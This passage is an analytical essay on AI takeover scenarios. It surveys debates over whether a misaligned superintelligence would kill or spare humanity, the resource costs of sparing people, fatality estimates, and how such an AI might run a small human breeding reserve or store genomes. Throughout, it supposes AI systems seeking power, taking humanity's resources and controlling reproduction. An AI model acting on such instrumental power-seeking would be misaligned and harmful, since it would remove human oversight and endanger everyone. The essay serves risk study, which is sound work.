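North Carolina sterilized people partly because it expected to pay for their children. An AI that recognized no duty to support anyone could avoid that expense by withdrawing support, or by taking the resources people live on.

Many researchers expect an AI that valued neither people's numbers nor their traits to take what people have, even if it has nothing against them. They argue from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things are useful for almost any goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends the thesis for power and resources. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and an AI that wanted to make paperclips would both get further with more energy, more matter and nobody able to interfere. People occupy land, use energy and might interfere. Unless the AI values something about them, it can better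 achieve its goals by taking what they have.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power may be no more useful for a goal than moderate power, and that an AI might do better with means suited to its particular goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. An AI that wanted to have fun tonight could stop gaining power early, but one that wanted as much pleasure as possible, with no limit in time or space, could always use more. They expect companies to build AIs with open-ended goals because such AIs are useful. They also think a sufficiently superior AI could take power with little effort. They call the argument credible but say it would take extensive evidence to establish.

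Soares applies this argument to human survival in *But why would the AI kill us?* Plants and animals contain energy that an AI could burn. The sun provides far more, and the AI could use both. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, Earth would freeze, killing everyone even if the AI never touched them. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could rival the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

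On this account the AI needs no policy on births, just as a company that drains a marsh to build a warehouse doesn't need to decide how many frogs may breed there.

Ordinary industry could have the same effect as collectors around the sun, and sooner. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20 terawatts. If an AI's factories ran on nuclear fusion, starting at humanity's current energy use and doubling it every year, they would release heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs in a little over nine years. That would be enough to warm the planet by at least 6 degrees Celsius.

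### What it would cost to spare people

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would spare Earth only if it wanted to, however little it would lose. He is answering the common reply that space is so large that an AI could leave Earth alone and hardly notice. Seen from the sun, Earth blocks about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would lose that share of the sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give away $77, but he will not send it to everyone who would like it.

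Christiano, in a comment on Soares's post, also suggests that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity. He guesses that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from speed, since an AI that kept Earth livable would have to expand more carefully. He thinks this would delay it by something like a month. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100.

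Soares's own figure for the energy in living things supports Christiano on this point. Soares recalls, without having checked recently, that burning everything alive on a square meter of ground would yield about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day. If so, burning the forests would give an AI only as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky says that if an AI wanted to keep people alive, it could do so even if the solar system were not large. Christiano agrees that an AI with no wish at all to spare people might kill them for tiny gains. They disagree about whether an AI would have even a very weak wish to spare people.

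### Whether an AI would care slightly

In an online exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that a slight concern for weaker creatures is probably common among intelligent minds. Humans are the only example so far, and he estimates that they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on what such creatures want. He expects an AI's motives to be varied and untidy, like those of humans, so at least a trillionth of its motivation might well be kind. Developers also train AIs to be helpful and to imitate people, who are often kind.

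Soares answered that an AI could "care" about people in many ways, few of which would leave people alive and well. He doubted that even humans have the kind of concern Christiano described. He thought that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for.

Christiano replied that this makes kindness sound harder than it is. Someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the plan will normally try another plan. An AI could notice that people do not want to be killed without having a complete theory of human welfare.

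Yudkowsky thinks that even a little care would be very hard to produce. In a follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, he granted that a tiny amount would be enough to save humanity. But he compared making an AI care a little with writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

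This comparison works if developers have to specify the right kind of care exactly. It is less convincing against Christiano, because he expects slight care to appear by accident, as it did in humans. Soares conceded that the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred. Those people would survive in a sense, but they would resemble the altered, contented people that an AI might breed if it valued human properties.

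Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, mainly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with one another might grab whatever they could, because one that waited a few days could lose the war. A weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win. Wells reports that Christiano repeated in his Toronto lectures that many people might die during a takeover, or soon afterward if nobody could keep the environment habitable.

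### Records, aliens and other bargains

An AI might also spare people for what it could learn or gain from them. It might want to know how a species like humans comes to build AIs, perhaps to predict what it will meet elsewhere in space. But it could learn most of this from records, and a few people would be enough for experiments.

Other powers might also want humans to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe what they consider the most plausible story in which humanity survives. The AI keeps records of people, its probes meet distant aliens, and the aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans in something like a zoo. The people have been dead for a long time before anyone revives them.

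Ryan Greenblatt thinks such bargains could save living people too. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he lists trade with aliens alongside stranger possibilities. An AI might suspect it was in a simulation run by someone testing how it treated the weak. It might also cooperate with distant minds it could never contact, because it expected them to reason as it did and return the favor. These ideas are speculative, and Soares has called one version "mumbojumbo". They matter here because sparing people might take so few of the AI's resources that even a small chance of a reward would justify it.

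The resources needed depend on what the AI would be preserving. Greenblatt estimates that keeping Earth in good condition would take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI with only a slight motive to preserve people could therefore choose an option that most of them would hate.

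A slight motive might also not be enough. An impatient AI could be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, and AIs in an industrial race might be unable to agree to slow down. Greenblatt also points out that human organizations almost never pursue goals they care about only slightly, however few resources those goals require, and the same might be true of an AI.

He thinks it 85 percent likely that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and 20 percent likely that such a motive would not be enough. Counting deaths in the takeover itself, he therefore expects about half of all people to die if AI takes over, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. One reader thought the chance of even slight care was at most 10 to 15 percent.

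John Clark Levin (2026) doubts that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity and spare the rest. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, he argues, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill an intermediate share. If AI takes over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. He groups extinction with outcomes in which the AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in "zoo-like conditions".

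None of these numbers is based on data, and the disagreement between them reflects how little anyone knows. Greenblatt's distinction between slight and sufficient motives is more useful than his percentages because it identifies what would have to go right.

### Sparing the living without wanting more

An AI that spared everyone alive today might still not care whether they had children. In the comments on Soares's post, Greenblatt counts it as survival if an AI lets everyone live out a normal lifespan, even if no human civilization follows. Such an AI could keep every promise to the living and still prevent all births, in which case the last human would probably die about 120 years later.

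Another AI might leave people alone. A different commenter there suggests that AIs trained on human culture may learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. This would give an AI a reason not to interfere with existing people, though not a reason to create people if none existed. People would then decide for themselves whether to have children, at least at first.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts such a future, in which humanity survives with a tiny share of the universe because AIs care slightly about its welfare. According to the post, the species now in danger of extinction are the ones that take a lot of resources to preserve, and people might not take as many.

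But a fixed share has to run out if a population keeps growing. Growing at 1 percent a year, 8 billion people would become about 168 trillion in a thousand years. Birth rates are now falling, so people might never come near the limit. If they did, the AI would have to give them more, prevent some births or let people go hungry.

### Preservation breeding

A trading partner might want a living human species that could continue indefinitely, and an AI might want one too, as a precaution. The AI would then need some births, but it wouldn't want a larger or better population. Zoos have the same aim in preservation breeding, where managers arrange births so that a small population keeps its existing genetic variety.

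Geneticists measure variety as the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from the population, are different. Small populations lose it by accident. Suppose N people have children, choosing partners at random. Between them they have 2N copies of each gene. Two copies drawn from their children's generation have a chance of 1/(2N) of coming from the same parental copy, and in that case they are identical, apart from new mutations. Variety therefore falls by 1/(2N) in each generation, and after t generations the share that remains is

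(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

Zoos often aim to keep 90 percent of a species' genetic variety for 100 years. If a human generation is 25 years, 100 years is four generations, so (1 − 1/(2N))⁴ must be 0.9, which gives an N of about 19. For 1,000 years, or forty generations, N has to be about 190.

| Effective number of breeders | Variety left after 100 years | Variety left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 13% |
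| 19 | 90% | 34% |
| 50 | 96% | 67% |
| 190 | 99% | 90% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 96% |

N, the effective number of breeders, is the size of an idealized population, with random mating and equal numbers of men and women, that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. If m men and f women have children, N is roughly 4mf / (m + f). One man and 99 women have an effective number of only about 4, because half of all the children's genes come from him. A slaveholder who used one man as the "breeder" for a whole plantation would therefore have reduced the genetic variety that zookeepers try to preserve.

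Good management instead raises the effective number. If every person has exactly two children who grow up to have children of their own, the effective number is almost double the number of parents. An AI could then reach 190 with 48 couples in each generation, which means 96 births every 25 years, or about four a year. If people lived to eighty, the reserve would hold about 300 people, far fewer than the 10,000 caretakers in the earlier example.

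A reserve this small would lose much that the formula does not measure. A genetic variant that makes up one in 1,000 copies of a gene has only about a one-in-three chance of being present among 190 randomly chosen founders. A population of 300 people also could not keep thousands of languages alive.

The manager's choices would look odd to both a slaveholder and a eugenicist. The manager might forbid a healthy, gifted woman to have a third child because she had many relatives in the reserve, but press a sickly man to become a father because nobody else had his genes. A slaveholder breeding for numbers would want the third child, and so would a eugenicist breeding for health or talent, who would probably not want the sickly man to have children.

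The California condor is a real example, with only 27 birds left in 1987, all in captivity. Some chicks later died of a form of dwarfism apparently caused by a single recessive gene. Geneticists recommended keeping possible carriers in the breeding program and avoiding pairs in which both birds might have the gene. Managers could have tried to get rid of the gene by stopping every possible carrier from breeding, as Punnett wanted eugenicists to do with people, but more than half of the birds might have been carriers, and the species would have lost too much genetic variety without them.

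### Stored genomes and a limit on births

An AI that wanted only the genes could store them as data instead of keeping people in the reserve, who would need food and could rebel. A person has two copies of about 3 billion letters of DNA, which take up about 1.5 gigabytes. The genomes of 8 billion people would fit on about 400,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, and far fewer if the AI stored only the places where people differ. The archive would include every rare variant and, with good backups, would lose none of them over a thousand years.

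Conservationists already use frozen cells in a similar way. All black-footed ferrets in the American breeding program descended from seven animals until 2020, when scientists cloned a female from cells frozen in 1988. She had no living descendants, and her clone carried genetic variety that the rest had lost. But the scientists had living cells and a domestic ferret to carry the clone. Nobody has yet made a human being from a sequence stored in a computer, and an AI would need an artificial womb or some living women to do it. A superintelligence might solve these problems, but a cautious one could keep a living reserve as well as the archive until it did.

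The strongest reason to keep people alive after that would be that someone wanted living people. A trading partner might pay more for a species with its languages and memories intact than for a set of files. The partner would probably also care how they lived, so people in a reserve kept for trade might be better off than people an AI kept only for their genes.

A reserve with a fixed number of places is a form of reproductive control. In the smallest reserve, the AI would decide whether each person had children, when there was room for them, and which partner would best preserve genetic variety. It would control every family more closely than most American slaveholders tried to, even though it had no use for people's labor and no preference among their traits.

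With room for a billion people, the AI could leave decisions about marriage and childbirth to couples until the population reached that limit. It could then require permits for births, or keep the food supply fixed and let hunger stop further growth. The second method would need no rules about marriage or childbirth, but parents would still have to choose between having another child and feeding the ones they had.

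The history of slavery suggests that such control can last even if people resent it, as a commenter on *Living with AGI* warns they might. Slaveholders in Virginia owned the children of enslaved women for two centuries, despite several revolts and conspiracies. It took a war to end the practice, and people in a reserve would have no outside army to free them.
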